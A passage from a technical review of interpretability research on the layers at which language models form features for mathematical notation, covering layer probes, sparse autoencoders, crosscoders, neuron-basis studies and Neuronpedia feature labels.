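| F1 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gain over the previous tested layer | | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

### Onset, peak and average depth

With a threshold of 0.9, the onset is layer 4. Another rule sets the threshold at 95% of the best score. That is 0.912 here, which layer 4 misses by 0.002, so the onset moves to layer 6. The peak is layer 8. It is also possible to average the layers, weighting each by its gain:

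$$\frac{2(0.18)+4(0.11)+6(0.04)+8(0.01)+10(-0.02)}{0.18+0.11+0.04+0.01-0.02}=\frac{0.92}{0.32}\approx 2.9$$

Dividing the layer number by 11 gives relative depths of 0.36, 0.55, 0.73 and 0.26 for the four answers. A researcher could therefore use the same curve to claim that the feature forms early, in the middle or late.

Each summary has a weakness. Under a fixed threshold of 0.9, a harder property whose best score is 0.85 has no onset. The 95% rule avoids this, but tiny differences in score can decide the result, as they do here. The peak is unreliable when the curve is flat, because 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94 may differ only by chance. Since the example skips the odd layers, an onset measured at layer 4 could actually be at layer 3.

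The gain-weighted average comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, who studied BERT, an earlier Google model that reads text in both directions. Their formula is

$$\bar\ell=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell},\qquad \Delta_\ell=\text{Score}(P_\ell)-\text{Score}(P_{\ell-1})$$

where $P_\ell$ is a probe that reads a weighted mix of layer ℓ and all earlier layers. They chose these cumulative probes because the information may be spread over several layers, and because later layers may discard it. The example above used single-layer probes, so it only borrows the formula. A cumulative probe would probably have stayed at 0.96 in layer 10 instead of dropping to 0.94, which would have raised the average from 2.9 to 3.3.

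The sums start at layer 1, so the average ignores whatever the probe can already do at layer 0. In BERT, layer 0 is the embeddings, and Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct there. This matters a lot for notation, because a caret or a backslash is a strong clue that a token belongs to a formula. If a probe recognised 90% of formula tokens from the embeddings and the rest only at layer 10, the average would still be 10. In the example, counting the initial 0.62 as a gain at layer 0 would lower the average from 2.9 to 1.0. The score at layer 0 should therefore always accompany the average.

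Tenney and colleagues also trained one probe on all layers at once, let it learn a weight for each layer, and averaged the layer numbers using those weights. In the 24-layer BERT, for many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1–7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9–20. They attribute this difference to shortcuts that solve the easy cases early, while the hard cases take longer. The largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. A feature's measured depth thus depends partly on whether depth means the layer where most examples become readable or the layer with the most useful representation.

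There may not be a single best layer. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* that the information for part-of-speech tagging in Dutch was spread over different parts of the network. Individual examples also vary in ways that an average over thousands of tokens hides. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes of Tenney and colleagues identified Toronto as a place in earlier layers and as a sports team only in later ones.

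Relative depth makes models of different sizes easier to compare. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT provide some support for using it, since the most important layers for a task were at roughly the same relative position in both. But studies number their layers differently. Layer 0 can mean the embeddings or the output of the first layer, and this difference alone shifts the relative depth by 0.09 in a 12-layer model.

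### Why activations and dictionaries are hard to compare

Curves based on how strongly a feature is active have a further problem, because the vectors change size between layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the average length of the residual stream vector increases with depth in six Pythia models. If every number in the vector doubles, an encoder with the same weights and no constant term returns activations twice as large, even though the feature makes up the same share of the vector. This growth is one likely cause of the problem with the fixed cut-off of 5.0 in GPT-2 Small.

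The unit of an SAE activation is also partly arbitrary. An entry contributes its activation times its direction to the reconstruction, and for any positive number *c*,

$$f_i\,d_i=\left(\frac{f_i}{c}\right)(c\,d_i)$$

so halving the activation and doubling the length of the direction changes nothing. Many SAEs fix the length of $d_i$ to remove this freedom. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, use it to compare layers of Google's Gemma 2. They set *c* to each entry's JumpReLU threshold, so that every entry becomes active at exactly 1. Before this adjustment, the average threshold rose with the length of the vectors. An activation of 5 could be strong in an early layer and barely above the threshold in a late one.

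AUC and Cohen's *d* are safer measures, because both stay the same if all of a feature's activations double.

Even after rescaling, dictionaries from different layers are not equivalent, because each SAE balances reconstruction accuracy against the number of active entries, and some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. With TopK, the researcher fixes the number of active entries and the error varies, whereas with a sparsity penalty both can vary. The Gemma SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used all had about 16,000 entries, but an average of 141 were active per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. A notation feature could therefore seem to vanish at layer 3 and return at layer 4 only because the layer 3 SAE allows fewer active entries.

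A feature can also be present in the activations but missing from the SAE's reconstruction. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, checked for this in GPT-2 Small. When features had no counterpart in the next layer's dictionary, they looked for the features' directions in what the next SAE had failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of them, which suggests that the features had disappeared, perhaps by splitting or merging with others. The check would miss a feature whose direction had changed.

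### Was the feature built at that layer?

Even a fair comparison shows only where a feature is readable. To find out whether a layer formed the feature, researchers can compare it with the token embeddings, an untrained network, and the hidden state just before the layer.

Comparing features with token embeddings takes the least computation. Cho and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each single-token feature's direction in the SAE and the embedding of its token. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.67, and it fell with depth. If a caret feature at layer 6 still points along the caret's embedding, it is probably just the embedding carried forward from the input. But features that were not tied to a single token also had an average similarity of 0.39 with the embedding of the token that activated them most,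 so a moderate similarity is only weak evidence of this.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used the model from before the first training step. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

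A language model labelled 100 entries per SAE, and the researchers scored the labels with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest models. One likely reason for the overlap is that the embedding stays in the residual stream even when the layers around it are random, so an SAE can still find the tokens. A convincing label for "caret" at layer 20 is therefore no evidence that training formed the feature at that layer.

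The features of the trained and randomised models did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, which is zero if a single token accounts for all of a feature's activation. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise, so their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A symbol feature in a late layer could therefore exist without any learning, but a feature that covers the digits, letters and operators of a formula and ignores the same characters elsewhere would be harder to explain without it. Such a feature still needs to be compared with those in a randomised model, because even random attention mixes in some information from earlier tokens, and a caret two positions back might be enough for a probe to recognise a formula.

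The most direct test compares a layer's output with and without the layer's own contribution. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, do this for feed-forward blocks. If *r* is the residual stream after the layer, *m* is what the feed-forward block added, and *E* is the encoder of that layer's SAE, the change caused by the block is

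$$\Delta z=E(r)-E(r-m)$$

If a formula feature has an activation of 6 with the block's output and 5.8 without it, the block added almost nothing, so the feature came from an earlier layer or from attention. If the activation without the block is 0, the block supplied something essential. Both values come from the same SAE, which avoids the problem of comparing two dictionaries. Droste and colleagues have not extended the method to attention, although attention must help form context features.

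### Matching features in neighbouring layers

Researchers can also trace a feature across layers by looking for its counterpart in the next layer's dictionary. Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and correlated the activations of every pair of features in adjacent layers. They counted a feature as passed through if its best correlation was at least 0.95, as disappearing if it had no such match in the next layer, and as appearing if it had none in the previous layer. One feature for panic passed from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers.

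Cho and colleagues studied the same SAEs but compared directions instead of activations, counting a cosine similarity of 0.3 as a match. From layer 0 to layer 1, 86.8% of features had no match, but from layer 1 to layer 2 only 16.0% had none. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and below 5% in later layers. By this measure most of the change happens at the very start, whereas comparing activations shows it continuing throughout and increasing towards the end.

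The thresholds explain part of the difference, since a correlation of 0.95 is strict and a cosine of 0.3 is lenient. The methods also define "the same feature" differently. A feature can respond to the same tokens while its direction changes, or keep roughly the same direction while becoming more specific. Balcells and colleagues found what looks like an example of the second case. A feature at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. A general caret feature could develop into one for exponents in the same way, and a strict match would count this as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

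Some new features looked like combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names with a focus on Estonia. An exponent feature might similarly require both a digit and a preceding caret. These are correlations, and when the researchers switched features off, the effects often but not always matched them.

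Balagansky and colleagues matched the entries of two SAEs without using any text. They paired the entries one to one to minimize the total difference between their weights, then had a language model judge whether the labels in each pair meant the same thing. When they started from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2, similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. In the earliest layers almost no pairs had the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The researchers attribute this mainly to the uneven sparsity of the early SAEs, and choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity did improve the match. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the SAEs for layers 5 to 9 all had between 68 and 73 active entries. The researchers also suggest that early features may have several meanings, which would make their labels harder to compare. Symbol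 features should form in the first ten layers, where this method fails, so it is a poor guide to them.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) extends matching to SAEs trained on the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. If a feature in the residual stream points the same way as one in a feed-forward output, the feed-forward block may have introduced it. Droste and colleagues tested this by removing feed-forward features in Pythia-160M and measuring the effect on features in the residual stream after layer 8. When the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, removal had a strong effect (at least two standard deviations) in 70.2% of tested cases.

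Similar directions are decent evidence that a block contributed to a feature, but low similarity is not evidence against a contribution. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong effects, neither the feed-forward feature nor the feature already in the stream had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the result. In a smaller test on Gemma-3-4B, limited to the 30,000 most promising candidates, the figure was 53.6%.

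### One dictionary for all layers

Training a single SAE on all layers removes the need to match features between layers. Lawson and colleagues did this by treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each entry then has the same direction at every layer, and the same number of entries is active at each layer. Lawson and colleagues expected an entry to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones, because the residual stream preserves information.

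For a given token, however, an entry was usually active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. Suppose an entry is active only at layer 2 for one token and only at layer 8 for another, equally strongly. The variance of its depth is 0 for each token but 9 over both. In the real models, the variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of the entry's variance over all tokens. A formula feature with an average depth of 5 could therefore rarely be active at layer 5.

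A crosscoder takes all the layers as input at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it by

$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\ell}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\ell}=W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

where $a^\ell$ is the activation vector at layer ℓ. Each entry has one activation per token but a separate direction for each layer, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present there. The researchers rescaled each layer's activations before training so that layers with long vectors would not dominate.

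In preliminary results from a crosscoder trained on an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict but still drifted considerably. This drift could explain why the multi-layer SAE showed so little persistence, since a feature that rotates would need a new entry every few layers. But when Lawson and colleagues converted each layer's activations to a more similar coordinate system, their findings stayed much the same, so drift that one fixed conversion per layer can undo is not the full explanation.

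Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the stream before a feed-forward block and on the block's output. Some features were present only before the block, some were present in both places, and some were newly computed by the block. One new feature responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs were features for particular words such as "special". Similar evidence could show that a layer builds a feature for squaring from separate features for `^2` and "squared".

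Profiles based on the length of the directions can mislead. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models and compared two measures of how widely a feature is spread. One uses those lengths. The other sets one layer's input to zero at a time and records $S_\ell$, the average relative change in the feature's activation. Both have the form

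$$c=\frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}$$

with the lengths in place of $S_\ell$ for the first measure. The result is 1 if everything depends on one layer and 8 if all eight matter equally. In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 by length but only about 2 by effect.

Demou and colleagues then redesigned the crosscoder to encourage features that use several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the new version's feature for American states and cities scored 6.9 by effect. Its features for digits, code punctuation and closing brackets all scored 1.0, even though their lengths gave values between 5.5 and 6.2. The effect score reflects which layers the crosscoder reads, and reading one layer is enough if a digit is equally visible in all eight, so a score of 1.0 does not mean that a symbol feature exists at only one layer. The experiment also left out the early layers, where symbol features are most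 likely to form.

### Subject features in Pythia-12B

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used SAEs to study features across depth, training time and model size. Their model was Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers and activation vectors of 5,120 numbers. They took 26,074 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two collections of exam questions on subjects from law to physics. They ran each question and its answer options through the model, without the letter of the correct answer, and kept only the activation at the last token.

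The researchers used an unusually small SAE, with 512 entries of which only one could be active per question, because these settings gave the most accurate labels. It had a tenth as many entries as the vectors have dimensions, and only 211 were ever active during training. Because only one entry is active per question, the SAE sorts questions into groups more than it lists everything a question contains. A language model labelled each entry from ten questions, then had to pick out the five of ten new questions that activated it. The researchers kept entries with an F1 above 0.9, which allows at most one false positive and no misses.

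They trained SAEs at several layers and applied each one to the other layers. Entries from layers 0 and 2 were very active early on, dropped sharply in the middle and partly returned near the output. Those from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around their own layer, and those from layer 30 stayed active over a wider range of late layers. A comparison of the activation vectors also separated layers 1–3 and layer 36 from the layers between them. The researchers suggest that the network suppresses early word-level information during its main computation and restores it for the prediction. It is just as possible that the information remains throughout in another form, because an encoder trained at layer 0 would fail to detect it at layer 15 if directions drift as much as the crosscoder results suggest.

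To measure when features appear during training, Sawmya and colleagues applied the SAE from the finished model to 25 saved versions, from the untrained network to the finished model. During the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3% of the entries were active. The share rose unevenly after that. It fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000, and exceeded 99% at the end of training (step 143,000). Mathematics, physics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues think the frequent numbers, symbols and formal language in the training text may explain the early start.

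A simpler explanation is that a single entry could have produced the whole pattern. The researchers assigned entries to subjects by comparing each entry's label with the subject's name, so one entry can belong to several subjects. The entry labelled "Logical and Mathematical Concepts" is on the lists of all five early subjects and none of the four late ones. The list for mathematics also includes "Human Perception and Interaction". Because the SAE selects the strongest entry however poor the match, even an untrained network can activate a few entries.

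The comparison of model sizes has a similar weakness. Fewer than 5% of the entries were active in models with up to 160 million parameters, while about 95% were active at 410 million. To apply the same SAE to all of them, the researchers first rotated each smaller model's activations to fit those of Pythia-12B. One measure of that fit also rose sharply at 410 million, so a better fit may explain part of the jump.

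Newer studies of training avoid relying on the final SAE. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a new SAE for each layer of each saved version of the model, and links features whose activations correlate at 0.5 or more. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trains crosscoders on several saved versions together, which lets a feature's direction change during training.

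The larger problem for studying notation is that *The Birth of Knowledge* measured activity at the last token of each exam question, after all the formulas and answer options, and labelled the questions by subject. A word problem with no symbols counts as mathematics, while a question full of equations may count as physics or economics. The early activity in mathematics therefore reflects subject matter and does not show when, or at which layer, the model begins to recognise a formula.

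## Do single neurons respond to LaTeX and code, and in which layers?

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues labelled individual tokens inside formulas and searched every layer for neurons that respond to them. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 6 to 32 layers, all trained on the same text in the same order. They trained sparse probes, each limited to a few neurons, on more than 100 properties in ten collections, including parts of speech, the occupations of famous people, and LaTeX.

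### Probing for the parts of a formula

The LaTeX collection consists of the first 1,024 tokens of each of 4,486 papers from the online scientific archive arXiv. The study reports 14 properties for this collection but names only 12. Eight concern formulas: mathematics in general, inline formulas, displayed formulas, superscripts, subscripts, fractions, numerators and denominators. The other four are titles, authors, abstracts and references.

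Gurnee and colleagues labelled the tokens between two delimiters but not the delimiters themselves. In `x_{12}`, only the digits count as the subscript. A probe therefore can't succeed just by recognising the opening `_{`, because the model has to carry that information forward to the digits. The probe could still learn that digits and single letters are common in subscripts. For numerators, half of the negative examples came from denominators, so a neuron that responds to fractions in general would produce many false positives.

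These tests of notation features are well designed, but the study doesn't break down the LaTeX results by layer. It shows them only in charts arranged by model size, and its tables contain only averages over all properties and models. In the best layer, the best single neuron had an average F1 of about 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron. With eight neurons, the figures rose to about 0.91 and 0.76. The LaTeX scores could have been well above or below these averages.

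The text gives a score for one LaTeX property, the title of a paper. The neuron for this property reached an F1 above 0.95, although most of its activations were on section titles. A formula neuron's score could be misleading in the same way, because the first 1,024 tokens of a paper rarely reach its tables or bibliography. A neuron that responded to those as well as to formulas might still score highly.

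### Shared neurons in early layers, context neurons in the middle

The study is more informative about the general order in which features appear. To examine early layers, Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases, including "prime factors" and "second derivative", and looked for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to either word when it is paired with a different one. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but like the three "social security" neurons from the same experiment, they also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the six-layer model, at a relative depth of 0.2, responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

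Detecting a pair of tokens takes very little computation. Let *x* be 1 if the current token is `2`, let *y* be 1 if the previous token is `^`, and let both be 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

is active only when both conditions hold. The −1 is a negative bias, which keeps the neuron off when only one condition holds. Large input weights combined with large negative biases are also what the researchers expected from neurons that detect many phrases in superposition. They found this pattern in the early layers of all seven models and concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest. They acknowledge that something else could have produced the weights.

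They also explain why word pairs suit superposition. Only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so a neuron shared by "prime factors" and "social security" never has to represent both at once. The language of a passage can overlap with other features, since a French text can also be a legal text or contain formulas. By this reasoning, `^2` could share its neurons with unrelated pairs, while "inside a formula" would be better represented by a dedicated neuron. This is an extrapolation, since none of the 21 phrases contains a symbol.

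A model may not need a dedicated neuron for a single symbol. When the researchers looked for prefixes and suffixes, probes limited to a few neurons did poorly, but a probe with access to many did fairly well. Their explanation is that a prefix belongs to a single token, so the token's embedding already contains it. The same is true of a caret or a backslash, which is another reason a model might lack a caret neuron.

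To study longer contexts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained probes to predict the passage's language, programming language or source. They found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that are active on nearly every token of French, of US patents or of code in the Go programming language. The Go neuron is in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia 1B, at a relative depth of 0.40. Many programming languages have the keyword `return`, but this neuron responds to it only in Go code, so it is not a feature for the symbol itself.

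Many of the code context neurons are inactive inside comments, where programmers write ordinary prose, and the French context neuron also responds to French names in non-French text. These exceptions make sense, but they show how hard it is to say exactly what a neuron represents.

It's also unclear whether formula neurons should be in the middle layers. Recognising French may require many weak clues from a long passage, but a formula often starts with a dollar sign or a command such as `\frac`, and an earlier layer could recognise it from that one strong clue. However, many formulas last only a few tokens, so a formula neuron would have to switch on and off much faster than a neuron for French.

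To test whether the models use their context neurons, the researchers set one neuron to zero on every token and measured the loss, which is higher when a model predicts the text worse. Removing a French neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest. The loss on other kinds of text was nearly unchanged. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons (524,288 against 12,288), so the effect shrank roughly in proportion. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but a small effect in a large model is not good evidence that a neuron is irrelevant.

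Larger models may also use several neurons for features that share one neuron in a smaller model. The researchers suggest that a small model might have one neuron that responds to words in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. If a formula neuron split like this, the best single neuron for "formula" would score worse in the larger model, even though that model distinguishes more kinds of notation.

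### The return to neurons in 2026

After 2023, many researchers turned from neurons to SAEs because they believed that most neurons mixed too many features to interpret. Several works from 2026 dispute this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline. Those comparisons used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output instead of the neurons, and there is no particular reason to expect those coordinates to match features.

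They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their average activations. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

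where *m* is the strength of the preference for the correct verb in the full model (*M*), with only the chosen neurons intact (*C*), and with every neuron replaced (∅). If these three values were 5, 4.8 and 1, the faithfulness would be 3.8/4 = 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough to bring it close to 1, and replacing only those neurons removed almost all of the preference. Circuits built from output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger. With an improved way of estimating effects, neurons did about as well as SAE features from the same blocks. Arora and colleagues studied grammar and the capitals of American states, so it remains to be seen whether so few neurons would be enough to process an exponent.

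In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, makes the broader argument that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an image model called InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In another well-known example, the network seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover it, now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

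He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. He then varied the size of the network 300-fold. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share neurons, these networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

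Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to neurons gradually expanding what they respond to during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A caret neuron could plausibly expand in the same way to include Python's `**` and then the word "squared". Its triggers would look unrelated to anyone who sorted them by their characters, even though the neuron had become something close to a meaning feature.

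Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards for "interpretable", so they don't measure how much neurons have changed. Cammarata also notes that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count.

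Some researchers are unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role far more important than the others, though the researchers accept that some are polysemantic. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons,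 and a second model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence that neurons respond to notation than it seems, because the comparison was with random text. A neuron that responds to academic writing in general could be labeled "LaTeX" and still do well on the same test.

The 92.2% figure may also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire test had also left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included in the ranking, the model Goodfire tested needed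 about 12% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. That is still a small share, but tracing everything the model does with one formula could mean examining a very large number of neurons.

inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent most formulas to one expert, many of that expert's neurons would seem to be formula neurons, simply because they rarely received anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. The author has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends less on the identity of the token.

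Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. A neuron in layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

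A notation neuron could look mixed for the same reason. A neuron that promotes the caret token might be active before exponents in LaTeX and before exclusive-or in Python. It would promote the same token in both cases, but it would not be evidence that its layer can distinguish mathematics from code.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This seems to conflict with the drift in feature directions that Lindsey and colleagues saw in their crosscoder. If the same is true of neurons that respond to notation, researchers could compare an exponent neuron in an early layer with one in a late layer without matching two dictionaries.

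These works highlight neurons related to things like Colorado, the *Titanic* and the name John. They make single neurons more credible as evidence, but the Go neuron is still the clearest example of one that tracks symbolic text at a known depth.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

In older work, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons and SAE features from the same one-layer model for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. That model was tiny, so the gap may be much smaller in modern models. The 2026 figures for neurons can't show whether it is, because they don't include the same rating for SAE features.

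SAEs should be most useful in the early layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* starts from superposition, which the phrase neurons in Pythia illustrate well. An SAE can represent "social security" as one feature even though the model spreads it over several neurons, and could do the same for `^2`. The Goodfire results are strongest for a neuron's most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. In Pythia, some unrelated phrases activated the "social security" neurons more strongly than the phrase itself, so looking only at the extremes could miss the phrase.

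SAEs can also be trained on parts of the network that have no neurons, such as the residual stream. Attention can copy directly into the stream the information that a formula has begun, and that information might exist there only as a direction. An SAE or a probe trained on the stream could find that direction.

SAEs also have drawbacks. Arora and colleagues point out that an SAE reproduces the model imperfectly and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Its features can also split or absorb one another. For example, a feature for "inside a formula" might not activate on digits because a narrower feature for digits in formulas activates instead.

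Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than ordinary probes trained on labelled examples, much like the SAE entries that Kantamneni and colleagues tested.

Neurons have one advantage for measuring depth. The model computes a layer 6 neuron's activation at layer 6, whereas a residual-stream SAE feature may reflect information from any earlier layer. But the neuron may be responding to a feature that an earlier layer built. Gurnee and colleagues considered this possibility for neurons that track facts about people, because removing them one at a time had very little effect. The Go neuron could also be responding to a "Go code" direction from an earlier layer, in which case its relative depth of 0.40 would be where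 the model uses the distinction between Go and other code rather than where it first makes it.

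## At which layers do sparse autoencoders find features for mathematical notation?

Neuronpedia lists SAE features labelled as mathematical notation at almost every depth, from the token embeddings of GPT-2 Small to the last few layers of larger models. It also lists the tokens that each feature makes more likely as the model's next output.

| Neuronpedia entry | Label (shortened) | Some of the tokens it promotes |
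|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | mathematical equations or symbols | `\`, `{\`, `\"` |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | mathematical expressions | `expressions`, `terday`, `hops` |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | mathematical expressions, display styles | `frac`, `display`, `begin` |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | mathematical notation symbols | `\`, `_{`, `^{` |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 2 | mathematical notation or structures | `[`, `$[`, `{[` |
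| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | LaTeX expressions with cases | `\\`, `)\\`, `;\\` |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 3 | LaTeX symbols and notation | `Leg`, `agini`, `abant` |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | mathematical symbols and expressions | `ustos`, `/Gate`, `newObj` |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 21 | notation and formatting in equations | `argar`, `orsi`, `ames` |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 | mathematical expressions and symbols | `$`, `$,`, `}$` |
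| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | mathematical symbols in equations | `(-`, `[-`, `=-` |

The layer numbers don't mean the same thing in every model. The GPT-2 autoencoders read the residual stream before the numbered layer, while those for Llama and Gemma read it after. GPT-2's layer 0 feature is therefore computed from the embeddings alone. It looks like a feature for the backslash symbol. Programmers also use backslashes in file paths and before quotation marks, so the feature's label covers only one of the places where it should be active.

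Several of the later entries seem to help predict what comes next in a formula. GPT-2's layer 8 entry promotes `frac`, `begin` and `align`, which follow a backslash in LaTeX. Llama's layer 28 entry promotes dollar signs, alone or with a comma or full stop, so it may respond near the end of a formula. Gemma's layer 24 entry promotes the double backslash that ends a line in a multi-line formula, and suppresses tokens that would close the formula. Llama's layer 29 entry promotes minus signs attached to an opening bracket or an equals sign, and suppresses free-standing dashes. It also promotes some tokens that are more typical of code, so it may respond to negative numbers in general.

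Other labels are doubtful. The layer 1 entry in GPT-2 promotes the word "expressions", and a second language model labelled it as terms associated with expressions and syntax, so it may have nothing to do with formulas. Gemma's layer 2 entry promotes opening square brackets of every kind. On Neuronpedia, three language models labelled an entry at Gemma's layer 16 as mathematical notation, "Code or mathematical expressions", and "citations and medical text", respectively.

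Other labelled entries appear at layers 1, 2 and 9 of Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B. These examples are too few to show how many notation features each layer has. Each GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 entries, and searching the labels is too unreliable a way to count the relevant ones.

GPT-2's layer 0 entry is active on about one token in 9,000, and Gemma's layer 24 entry on about one in 160. This gap could come entirely from the text Neuronpedia used, which was web pages for GPT-2 and the Pile, which includes many scientific papers in LaTeX, for Gemma.

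### Counts by layer

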